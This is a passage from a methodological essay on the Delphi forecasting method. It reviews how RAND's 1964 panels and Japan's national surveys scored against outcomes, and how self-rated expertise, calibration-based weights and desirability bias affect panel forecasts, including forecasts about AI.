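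Turoff had been promoting Delphi as a general means of communication since at least 1971, and Sackman had complained about it, so Linstone and Turoff were not inventing this position to escape his criticism. They also did not deny that users made serious mistakes. Linstone ended the handbook with a checklist of eight pitfalls, including "illusory expertise", "sloppy execution" and "overselling", which are close to three of Sackman's charges.

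On this account, several of Sackman's objections lose their force. The members of a discussion don't need to be a random sample, and a standard error has little use when the result is a list of arguments. If the arguments are good, it also matters less whether experts or laymen supplied them. Sackman partly agreed, since he accepted Delphi as an informal way of exploring a problem and praised its founders for letting people in different places build knowledge together.

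A claim about communication still needs evidence, and the definition makes it hard to know what would count against it. If Delphi is by definition a process that makes a group effective, a failed exercise can be dismissed as not properly Delphi. Researchers can do better by measuring something specific, as in two studies OBrien describes. Van de Ven found that Delphi groups produced more and better ideas than groups that met and talked, and Nardoni found that educational planners on a Delphi panel considered more factors important than planners who answered a single questionnaire. But Barnette and colleagues found that further rounds added little useful information beyond a narrower spread of answers. These results suggest that Delphi can help people list ideas, but they give less support to the claim that repeated feedback helps a group think.

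Treating Delphi as a method of communication justifies a policy Delphi whose organisers report positions and reasons, but it gives no reason to trust a forecast. Helmer seems to have understood this, because he continued to claim that Delphi was slightly more accurate than other procedures, which needs the kind of evidence Sackman demanded.

Organisers sometimes published a panel's figures while cautioning that they were not scientific predictions. In a 1973 study of the social effects of multinational computer systems, Nanus, Wooten and Borko questioned 56 eminent panelists, most of them active in the field. They said that the results were more like structured brainstorming than scientific prediction, and admitted that the panelists were probably inclined to promote the importance of their own subject, but they still published the distributions of the answers and some percentages. Planners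 who base a decision on such figures are using them as estimates, and they cannot judge from a disclaimer about brainstorming how far wrong the figures might be.

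## How past technology forecasts by Delphi panels turned out

Sackman complained in 1974 that Delphi organisers published new forecasts without checking the old ones. Many of the dates that early panels predicted have now passed, and several researchers have checked the forecasts. The panels' scores look fairly good, but they depend heavily on how precisely the organisers worded each question and how generous the scorers were.

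### RAND's forecasts of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described the first use of Delphi for long-range forecasting. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 came from elsewhere, including six Europeans. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart and returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

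For most events, panelists gave the year by which they thought the event had an even chance of having happened, and the forecast was the median of their answers. Answers varied more for more distant events. When the median was 30 years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 20 to 50 years ahead. This interquartile range gives a rough tolerance for judging the forecasts.

| Event | Median | Interquartile range | Outcome by 2026 |
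|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Happened in 1969 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Too vague to judge |
| Automatic decision-making in wide use for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Too vague to judge |
| Wide and socially accepted use of drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Depends on whether antidepressants count |
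| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial fusion power |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Has not happened |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Has not happened |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Happened, with the first clear successes around 2000 |

These eight events are only examples, so their scores don't give a hit rate for the whole study. Two happened within the panel's range, and three had still not happened 26 years after it ended.

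The space panel was too optimistic about most of its more ambitious projects. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts includes a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. The panel's date ranges for events in the next 15 years were remarkably narrow, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetables that space specialists were working to. Panelists who take their dates from the same timetable will agree closely, but they will all be wrong if the government cuts the budget.

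The median date for the drug forecast moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. If antidepressants count, 1983 was by far the most accurate of the three dates. But the organisers reworded the question after the second round and admitted they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the new wording.

### The machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel's question was also reworded. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They next asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985–2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to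 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984–2000.

No machine could do this in 2000. Chatbots that accept both text and images became widely available in 2023 and routinely answer such questions, so they comprehend the tests in the panel's sense. Their scores are harder to judge. Only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so publishers have very few people at that level to compare a machine with. The questions may also have been in a machine's training data. Material from many widely used benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has turned up in such data, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers.

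Even if the best systems of 2026 do score above 150, the median date was more than 30 years too early. Gordon and Helmer found that the date by which panelists were 90 percent confident of an event was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date they gave even odds. For the IQ machine, that ratio would put 90 percent confidence at about 2011, still at least a decade too early.

The original question still can't be judged, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes an intelligence "significant". The new wording made the forecast much easier to check, but it also changed what was being forecast, since a machine could score above 150 on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on Earth.

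### A baseline for the population forecast

The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. Gordon and Helmer noted that these forecasts were well below a straightforward extrapolation of past growth. A planner without experts could have assumed that the world's population, then about 3.1 billion, would keep growing by 1.7 percent a year.

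| Year | Panel (billions) | Constant growth of 1.7% (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | – | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 2100 | 8 | 31 | – |

The panel's population forecast for 2000 was a billion too low, while the simple calculation, which assumed constant growth, was only 0.3 billion too low. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the world had nearly reached the panel's figure for 2100 about 80 years early. But constant growth would give 31 billion people by 2100, and demographers now expect around ten billion. The panel correctly predicted that growth would slow, but expected this too early. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the forecasts would have stayed so optimistic if the panelists had examined one another's reasons for another round or two.

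The panel on war gave probabilities, which are harder to check. Its median estimate in the last round was a 20 percent chance of another major war within 25 years. No such war happened, but events with a 20 percent chance usually don't, so this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Judging accuracy would require many 20 percent estimates, to see whether about a fifth of the events happened.

### Japan's national surveys

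Japan has the longest record of Delphi forecasts. Its government has run a national survey about every five years since 1971. The Science and Technology Agency ran the first four, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the rest. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the first five surveys and how NISTEP scored them. Each survey had two rounds and looked about 30 years ahead. Experts estimated when each of hundreds of "topics", such as the development of an HIV vaccine, would become reality.

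NISTEP had the twelve expert panels it set up for the ninth survey in 2009 review the old topics too. They classed each topic as fully, partly or not realised. A topic was partly realised if only some of it had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not from others. They judged about 70 percent of the topics to be at least partly realised.

*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) reports how each survey's forecasts had turned out about 20 years later. The last three columns of the table follow the most natural reading of the study's chart.

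| Survey | Topics | Responses | Fully realised (%) | Partly realised (%) | Not realised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21 | 63 | 16 |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20 | 51 | 29 |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10 | 58 | 32 |

Averaged across the surveys, weighted by number of topics, about 71 percent of topics were at least partly realised after 20 years, but only about 18 percent were fully realised. Some of the rest were not yet due. The fully realised share fell from each survey to the next, perhaps because later surveys contained more topics from basic science. Yokoo found that a survey's fully realised share grows as the years pass, while the unrealised share, about 30 percent, does not shrink much.

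The scorers were sometimes very generous in rating topics as partly realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that were realised more than five years early, all of them only partly. One was artificial intelligence that imitates the thought process of the brain, which the experts had expected in 2017 and the scorers considered partly realised in 2009. Another was a balance in the Earth's heat budget, brought about by renewable energy and less heat building up in the atmosphere, which few climate scientists would have called partly realised in 2009.

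The 70 percent figure also doesn't measure whether topics were realized on time. NISTEP did not compare forecast dates with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a topic was realized. A topic that the 1971 experts expected in 1980 would still count as a success if it arrived in 2005. The figure therefore reflects the judgment of the people who chose the topics more than that of the panel, whose main forecast was the date.

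### Which topics succeeded and which kept receding

Yokoo reports that health, medicine, life science, the environment and security had high shares of topics that were at least partly realised. Information and communication technology had an especially high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy generally did badly. Topics that the experts expected sooner were more likely to be realised than those they expected later. Life science was an exception. In the 1992 survey, 29 of the 46 life science topics forecast for after 2010 were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two such topics arrived early.

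Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the unrealised topics. Cost was often the obstacle in transport, construction, energy and space. In communications, people often adopted a rival technology first. The 1992 experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004, but other technology took its place. Experts in several surveys did foresee services that people now get through the internet, such as booking hotels and searching electronic libraries. Whether these forecasts count as successes may depend on whether the scorer looks for the service or the named technology.

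Solar cells are a similar case. The surveys of 1987 and 1992 asked when large amorphous silicon cells that convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity would come into practical use. Experts in the first survey expected them in 1998, and those in the second expected them in 2004. Nobody has brought such cells into practical use, but ordinary crystalline silicon panels now exceed 20 percent. The ninth survey dropped the material from the question. A precise topic is easier to score, but the forecast can fail because of a detail that matters little for energy planning.

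Some topics stayed about the same distance away for decades. In 1977 the experts expected a way of preventing the spread of cancer through the body by 1993. The later surveys put the topic to two groups, one in medicine and one in life science:

| Survey | Dates given by the two groups |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 |

The two groups' dates never differed by more than four years, but both groups were wrong each time. The ninth survey forecast the technique for 2023 and its general use in hospitals for 2032. Agreement between neighbouring disciplines is reassuring only if they have different reasons for their dates. Here, both may have assumed that a hard problem takes 15 to 20 years.

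The forecast for cloning, by contrast, was too late. In NISTEP's sixth survey, the median date for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. Shortly after the survey, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult animal. Yokoo considers this a typical weakness of Delphi, because the median leaves out the minority who see a breakthrough coming. The experts of 1971 had done better with a similar topic about laboratory animals, which they expected in 2000. Knowing far more about the difficulties may have misled the later experts.

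NISTEP has since had the topics of the fifth to seventh surveys scored more carefully. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the scorers made a first assessment, then searched public sources for evidence on every topic they thought at least partly realised. They referred topics they couldn't judge objectively to a wider network of experts and settled the final scores in meetings. This only partly answers Sackman's objection that Delphi's supporters would use opinion to validate opinion, because published evidence can show that a product exists, but somebody still has to decide whether it is in "widespread use".

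### Other checks of old forecasts

In *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique*, Ono and Wedemeyer (1994) revisited a 1970s Delphi study on the development of communications in Hawaii. They concluded that the panel had forecast accurately over 16 years, and took this as support for the method. But this was one panel in one field, and communications was also among the more accurately forecast fields in Japan. Without forecasts of the same developments by another method, nobody can tell whether the accuracy was due to Delphi.

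Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues made that kind of comparison in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), though not for Delphi alone. Events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, predicted dates most accurately. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate.

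This fits the Japanese results, in which most topics were at least partly realised but many of the predicted dates were inaccurate. Experts may prefer to write about developments that are already under way, while a person extending a trend has to commit to a figure and a date, so the result does not necessarily show that experts are good at foreseeing what will happen. The conclusion is also compatible with the experiment by Parenté and colleagues, even though further rounds in that experiment improved only the predictions of timing. Parenté and colleagues measured how much panelists improved between rounds, while Fye and colleagues measured how well different methods performed.

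### Why a high hit rate may mean little

The mix of easy and hard questions can affect a panel's score more than its skill does. Suppose two panels each forecast 100 events, and both get 90 percent of the easy ones right. The first panel has 60 easy events and gets 30 percent of its 40 hard ones right, so it scores 54 + 12 = 66. The second has 30 easy events and gets half of its 70 hard ones right, so it scores 27 + 35 = 62. The second panel scores lower even though it is better at forecasting. Real lists contain some very easy items. In 1964, RAND's science panel gave 1970 as the date for effective birth control by a pill or other cheap and simple means, although American doctors had been prescribing the pill since 1960.

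Forecasts may also help to bring about the events they predict. The Japanese government uses its surveys to plan research, so a topic with an early date and a high rating for importance may attract money that makes it succeed. Gordon and Helmer considered this problem after one of their panelists raised it. Let f(x) be the probability that an event will happen if the organisers announce a forecast of x. If the announcement encourages the event, f(x) rises with x, and if it discourages the event, f(x) falls. In either case, they argued, there is at least one forecast for which

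f(x₀) = x₀

so the panel can announce x₀ without making it untrue.

When a panel's forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be correct, so a correct forecast is not evidence of insight. Suppose a ministry funds a technology only if the panel gives it at least a 50 percent chance of success, and the technology has an 80 percent chance with the money and a 20 percent chance without it. A forecast of 80 percent would be right because the ministry would then fund the technology, and a forecast of 20 percent would be right because it would not.

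Gordon and Helmer did not believe their study would change history. Japan's surveys are more likely to have some influence. In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) used interviews and surveys to find out how much influence the participating experts thought Japan's surveys had. But experts' impressions can't show which topics succeeded because of the surveys. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the funding and progress of similar topics that the experts had rated differently.

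Most hit rates also lack a baseline. A hit rate of 70 percent would be impressive if trend extrapolation had scored 40 percent on the same topics, but not if it had scored 80. The best baseline for judging the effect of iteration is the first-round median. The scores for Japan and for RAND's 1964 study cover only final forecasts, so they can't show whether later rounds made the panels more accurate.

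NISTEP has the records to check whether a second survey round improves Delphi forecasts. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of its tenth survey. The second round moved the expected date two or three years later for about 20 percent of the topics and narrowed the range of answers by five years for about half. If the topics with later dates arrive later than the first round predicted, the second round will have improved their dates slightly. But a change of two or three years makes little difference for a topic like preventing the spread of cancer, which was decades late.

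### Resolved forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AGI are hard to check because almost none of the predicted dates have arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, since a new AI system can settle them within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. RAND's automation panel made the opposite mistake in 1964, when it expected the IQ machine decades too early. Because experts on machine intelligence don't always err in the same direction, organisers can't correct a new panel's dates simply by moving them earlier or later.

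The institute's panel is a repeated survey, not a Delphi study, because its members don't revise their answers to the same question over rounds of feedback. Its results are still relevant because a Delphi panel drawn from the same experts would probably start with the same bias, though the survey can't show whether feedback would reduce it.

It also can't show that the experts are too cautious about every aspect of AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI systems can do, how widely people use them and how much they change society. An expert who underestimates next year's benchmark scores may still be right about how long hospitals will take to adopt AI. A mixed panel needs separate questions on each, because its computer scientists may know most about capabilities and its economists about adoption.

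Benchmarks would also make it easy to repeat the old control-group experiments with real AI experts, since the organisers would know within a year whether the panelists who received feedback had forecast more accurately than those who answered again without it.

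## Whether self-rated experts should count for more

Members of a mixed panel know more about some questions than others, so organisers often ask them to rate their own knowledge. If panelists with high self-ratings are usually closer to the truth, organisers can improve a forecast without another round by giving those panelists more weight. Experiments at RAND suggest that self-ratings are better for identifying which questions a panel can answer than for identifying which panelists can answer them.

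### How organisers collect and use the ratings

Panelists normally rate themselves separately on each question. In Brown's population example, 1 was the most competent score, while Brockhoff used a scale from 1 to 5 on which 5 was the highest. Brockhoff also noted that RAND's students could compare all the questions before rating themselves, while his own participants saw one question at a time. People who see the whole list can at least rank the questions by how well they know them, but many real studies can't show all the questions at once.

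Organisers can discard answers from people who rate themselves below some cut-off. They can also calculate a separate median for those who rate themselves highly, or keep every answer and give theirs more weight. In an early RAND experiment with weighting, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg computed the group's answer from the panelists' ratings of their own competence (*Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, 1964). By the mid-1970s, according to Brockhoff, the managers of some forecasting groups were weighting answers this way.

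If panelist i gives the answer xᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the weighted mean is

weighted mean = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

Suppose three engineers each rate their expertise 4 and expect a technology in 10 years, while three economists each rate theirs 2 and expect it in 40. The plain mean is 25 years. The mean weighted by these ratings is (3 × 4 × 10 + 3 × 2 × 40) / (3 × 4 + 3 × 2) = 360/18 = 20 years, the same as if the organisers had invited six engineers and three economists and weighted them equally.

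The engineers may deserve the extra votes. But perhaps economists are simply more reluctant to call themselves experts, and an economist's 2 stands for as much knowledge as an engineer's 4. The forecast would then be five years earlier because of a difference in professional manners. It also depends on how the organisers happened to number the scale:

| Weight of each engineer | Weight of each economist | Weighted mean (years) |
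|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.7 |

The third row contains the same ratings as the first, but on a scale that starts at 0 instead of 1. This change alone makes the forecast two and a half years earlier. Brockhoff recognised that self-ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank people without measuring how far apart they are, so he described a group's expertise by its median rating and would not calculate a mean. A weighted average treats a 4 as twice a 2, which an ordinal scale can't justify.

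The last row shows what might happen if the economists learned that higher self-ratings gave their answers more weight, and all raised their ratings to 5. Organisers can discourage this by collecting the ratings before anyone has seen the group's answers.

The organisers could also divide each rating by the panelist's own average over the whole questionnaire. If the engineers average 4 and the economists 2, everyone has a weight of 1 on this question and the mean returns to 25. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they know overall. The organisers can't tell from the ratings alone which of the two they have removed.

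Even if self-ratings were perfectly accurate, the weights would need further justification. When errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate weighted mean gives each panelist a weight proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of that panelist's error. Weights of 4 for the engineers and 2 for the economists are therefore right if the economists' errors have twice the variance of the engineers'. Organisers could check this only by comparing a good number of earlier answers with the truth, and with that record they would have little need for self-ratings.

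### What RAND's experiments found

In some of RAND's 1968 experiments, students rated either their confidence in each answer or their relative competence, usually from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected the students with high self-ratings to be more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. The experiments failed to confirm this in every case. The correlation between accuracy and self-rating ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups.

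A whole group's average rating was far more useful. When two groups rated the same 20 questions, their average ratings correlated at between 0.60 and 0.95, so the groups largely agreed about which questions they could answer. The group's answer also tended to be closer to the truth on questions with a higher average rating.

A simple model explains how the ratings can fail for people and work for questions. Suppose that the rating panelist i gives on question q is

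rᵢq = aᵢ + k_q + e

where aᵢ is the panelist's general habit of scoring high or low, k_q is how well the group knows the question, and e is everything else. An average over the panel contains the same average habit on every question, so any difference between two questions comes mostly from k_q. An organiser who compares two people on one question has the opposite problem. The k_q is the same for both, and what remains is partly aᵢ, which may be nothing more than self-assurance.

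In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) tested whether the result for almanac questions also held for forecasts. In May 1969 they gave eight groups of about 20 students demographic, economic and political questions that would be settled within about six months. Each group answered 20 of the 40 questions, and they later found satisfactory answers to 32 of the 40. They compared the first-round results with those of 16 groups that had answered almanac questions.

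| Correlation with the group's error | Almanac questions | Short-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| Spread of the answers | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Both together | 0.49 | 0.67 |

For forecasts, the average rating and the spread together account for about 45 percent of the variation in error (0.67²), compared with 24 percent for almanac questions. This is quite a good result for two figures that take almost no effort to collect, and an organiser could use them to warn readers which answers are probably poor. Using both figures is only slightly better than using one, because groups also tended to disagree more on the questions they rated low.

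The answers of a confident but divided group deserve particular suspicion. Dalkey sorted his almanac questions by the group's average self-rating and by how far apart its answers were. When the average rating was 3 or higher and the answers were closest together, the group's median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15. When the rating was just as high but the answers were furthest apart, the factor was nearly five. The error was smaller on equally divided questions with slightly lower ratings, though Dalkey thought this difference might reflect the small number of cases. Still, a mixed panel could easily be both confident and divided if each discipline is sure of its own answer.

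In 1969, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran returned to the selection of subgroups in RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*, analysing whether organisers could validly use self-ratings to find a more accurate subgroup. RAND's researchers later became much more optimistic about this, and counted selection by self-rating among the changes that improved estimates far more than anonymity had. Brockhoff based one of his hypotheses on the positive finding, but cautioned that it came from factual questions.

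The arithmetic of averaging helps explain why selecting self-rated experts might work in one study and fail in another. Averaging over fewer people cancels out less of their individual error. If errors are independent and unbiased, five experts chosen from a panel of 20 will do better than the whole panel only if their typical individual error is less than half the panel's. For ten experts, the threshold is about 71 percent. If the panelists' errors are correlated at 0.3, averaging helps less, and the threshold for five experts rises to about 87 percent. Selection is therefore most promising when the subgroup is fairly large, its members know much more than the others, and the panel as a whole shares many of its errors.

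Weighting loses much less precision. A weighted mean of equally good, independent answers is as precise as a plain mean of (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² answers. For the three engineers and three economists, that is 324/60, or 5.4 answers instead of six. The main danger of moderate weights is that they increase the influence of any bias the high scorers share.

Dalkey also argued for keeping panelists with low ratings, because even the best-informed panelist seldom has all the relevant information, and an answer that pooled everyone's information would be better. He said he couldn't tell how much of the less knowledgeable panelists' information reached the final estimate, but he thought including them did little harm because they were more likely to improve after feedback.

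### Why the most knowledgeable may be the most optimistic

National foresight surveys provide evidence from real experts. The Austrian government commissioned one that ran from 1996 to 1998. According to ÖAW's *Delphi Austria*, 1,127 people from research, business, public administration and groups representing users answered a two-round questionnaire on nearly 300 technical and organisational innovations. The survey covered seven fields, including transport, organic food and medical technology for the elderly, and looked 15 years ahead.

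In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, the economist Gunther Tichy used this survey and a German one from 1993 to test self-ratings. He concluded that self-rating was an acceptable way to choose experts, but he also found that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge. He attributed this to the experts' involvement in the technology and to their underestimating how hard it is to get an innovation to work and to persuade people to adopt it.

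Among people with the highest self-ratings, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether the innovations would be realised, whether they were truly novel, and whether their country could lead in exploiting them commercially. The link between self-rating and optimism was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. Experts may underestimate obstacles more when a project looks routine, or when success depends on people changing how they work.

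However, Tichy compared experts with other panelists, not with actual outcomes. He first circulated the paper in 2002, when the Austrian survey's 15-year horizon was more than a decade from ending. The gap between the two groups could in principle mean that the other panelists were too pessimistic. The difference between business and universities makes his explanation more believable, since people in both can know a technology well but a company has more to gain from its success. That difference may also reflect desirability bias, a tendency to think an event more likely because one wants it.

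Weighting would make such a bias worse. In the earlier example of engineers who are eight years too early and economists who are four years too late, weighting the engineers by a self-rating of 4 and the economists by a self-rating of 2 would raise an evenly split panel's error from two years to four. The error would matter in a survey like Austria's, because the government used the results. ÖAW reports that the survey influenced new support programmes. It also reports that most of the proposals selected for a scheme of research centres were in fields the survey had identified as promising, so panelists who praised a field might have helped to fund it.

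Insiders can also be too pessimistic. The livestock specialists in Japan's sixth survey expected cloning much later than it came, and *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on technology forecasting, criticises scientists who insist that nobody can predict a technology but are certain it won't arrive for a long time.

Overconfidence is a related concern. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although they had strong incentives to judge uncertainty well. Overconfidence would distort a weighted mean if some people overrated themselves more than others, but not if everyone did so equally, because doubling everyone's weight leaves the result unchanged.

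In *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence*, Menkhoff compared forecasters' ratings of their own performance with their actual performance, both relative to the same peers. The forecasters were moderately overconfident on average, but many were underconfident. Overconfidence was lower among those with more working experience and higher among those who had recently been successful. Weighting forecasts by such ratings would therefore shift influence from experienced forecasters to recently successful ones, who may only have been lucky.

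Menkhoff's forecasters rated how well they predicted, whereas Delphi panelists usually rate how well they know the subject. A chip designer can honestly rate their knowledge of chips as high and still have no idea when a machine will match human intelligence. Organisers can ask about both, as Rowe and Wright did in their 1996 forecasting experiment, which recorded people's confidence as well as their self-rated expertise.

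### Weights from test questions

Organisers can test panelists instead of asking them how much they know. Brockhoff considered using factual questions, but noted that nobody had shown that people who answer them well also forecast well. One group he cites ranked experts partly by the quality of their comments and by their attentiveness, and measured their optimism with a price list for old gramophone records. Brockhoff also considered having other people rate the experts. That makes anonymity harder to preserve, and someone still has to decide who is qualified to judge.

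The best-known system for testing experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate, a low value that they think the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

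The model rewards calibration, which means that events happen as often as the expert's probabilities imply. Over 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above. If p is this expected set of proportions and s is the set the expert actually achieved, the model measures the mismatch as

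I = Σsⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With N seed questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2NI.

Suppose an expert's ranges are too narrow, and the true answers fall into the four intervals 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. Then I is 0.31, 2NI is 12.4, and the calibration score is about 0.006. An expert with the ideal pattern scores 1. The model also scores how informative the ranges are, because someone could be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful. The weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen level of calibration may receive no weight. If the two experts are equally informative, the second has about 170 times the weight of the first, a much larger difference than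 any five-point self-rating could produce.

These weights depend on evidence, so a discipline can't gain influence merely by rating itself highly. But they also depend on the number and choice of seed questions. With only ten seed questions and answers in the same proportions, the score would be 0.10 instead of 0.006. The choice of questions may also favour one discipline. Questions about computing costs would probably favour engineers, and questions about how quickly firms adopt software would probably favour economists.

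*SSC Journal Club*, a commentary on a study in which experts and others predicted the results of experiments, gives some support to testing panellists. Non-experts who did well on similar problems predicted as well as the experts. However, organisers of a long-range study may have no similar questions with known answers.

Equal weights are the obvious fallback because they need no test or self-rating, and nobody can manipulate them by claiming more expertise. They aren't neutral, though, because the organisers still decide how many people to invite from each discipline.

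### Specialists and outsiders on AI panels

No group on an AI panel should obviously count for more, because no discipline covers both the technology and its effects on society. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* cites an analysis that found little difference in accuracy between experts' and non-experts' forecasts about AI. It also reports Donald Michie's 1973 poll of 63 people working in or around AI, all of whom could reasonably have called themselves experts. Seventeen of them expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, which did not happen, while 26 thought it would take more than 50.

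Tichy recommended panels with a fair mixture of levels and kinds of knowledge, and this seems right for AI. Organisers should still collect self-ratings, because the average rating may show which questions the panel is poorly equipped to answer. On a mixed panel they should give the average for each discipline, since the same overall average may mean that everyone knows a little or that half the panel are specialists and the other half know almost nothing. They should also publish the specialists' and outsiders' answers separately, weighting everyone within each group equally. Readers who trust the specialists more can then give their answers more weight and see how much difference it makes.

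Test questions are most promising for near-term forecasts, such as benchmark scores. If a researcher's forecasts of next year's benchmarks prove well calibrated, their forecasts for the year after deserve some extra weight. But that record is little evidence of how well they can forecast unemployment or the chance of a catastrophe.

Filtering by self-rating can also distort rankings, because different people rate different items. A 2025 panel on AI risks asked its members to rate only the risks they said they knew, which spared them from guessing. But if engineers generally give low probabilities and lawyers high ones, a legal risk may rank above a technical one simply because lawyers rated it. Organisers can check for this by comparing only risks that the same people rated.

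Often the best way to use different kinds of expertise is to divide the question. Suppose the three engineers meant that the technology would work in 10 years, and the three economists accepted this but expected common use to take another 30. The forecast for common use would then be 40 years. Any weighted mean that gives the engineers some influence would be lower, but the organisers would get the 40-year forecast by asking the engineers when the technology will work and the economists how long it will then take to come into common use.

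## How wishes affect probability estimates

Tichy's business panelists may have been more optimistic than his academics because they wanted the technologies to succeed. Desirability bias can raise estimates of events people want and lower estimates of events they fear. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) gives an example from early clinical trials, where data are scarce. Without careful guidance, experts sometimes stated the treatment effect they wanted to see rather than the one they expected.

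### Three things that look similar

People often build what they want, so a desirable technology may be more likely to be developed. If governments and charities want a malaria vaccine, they will probably pay for the research. A panelist who raises her estimate for that reason is using evidence. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that engineers find it hard even to describe future events precisely, because later decisions affect the system and how people use it.

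Specialists may also be optimistic about how soon everything in their own field will happen, including developments they dislike. For example, an engineer who works on face recognition but opposes mass surveillance would expect widespread surveillance too early because of optimism about her field, but too late because of desirability bias. When specialists like a technology, both errors make their forecasts too early, so researchers can distinguish the two only by using forecasts of unwelcome developments.

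Social desirability bias, which is distinct from desirability bias, is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) lists it as a possible weakness of a survey of 22 people in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A respondent might give a hopeful answer while privately expecting failure. Anonymity should reduce this, but it can't correct a panelist's sincere overoptimism.

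### How researchers look for the bias

Organisers ask each panelist how likely an event is and how desirable it would be, often on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable). The analyst then takes one item at a time and checks whether the panelists who want the event more also think it more likely. Suppose six panelists judge whether driverless buses will be common in cities by 2040 (the numbers are invented):

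| Panelist | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability (percent) | 35 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The correlation is 0.83, and on average each extra point of desirability goes with ten more percentage points of probability.

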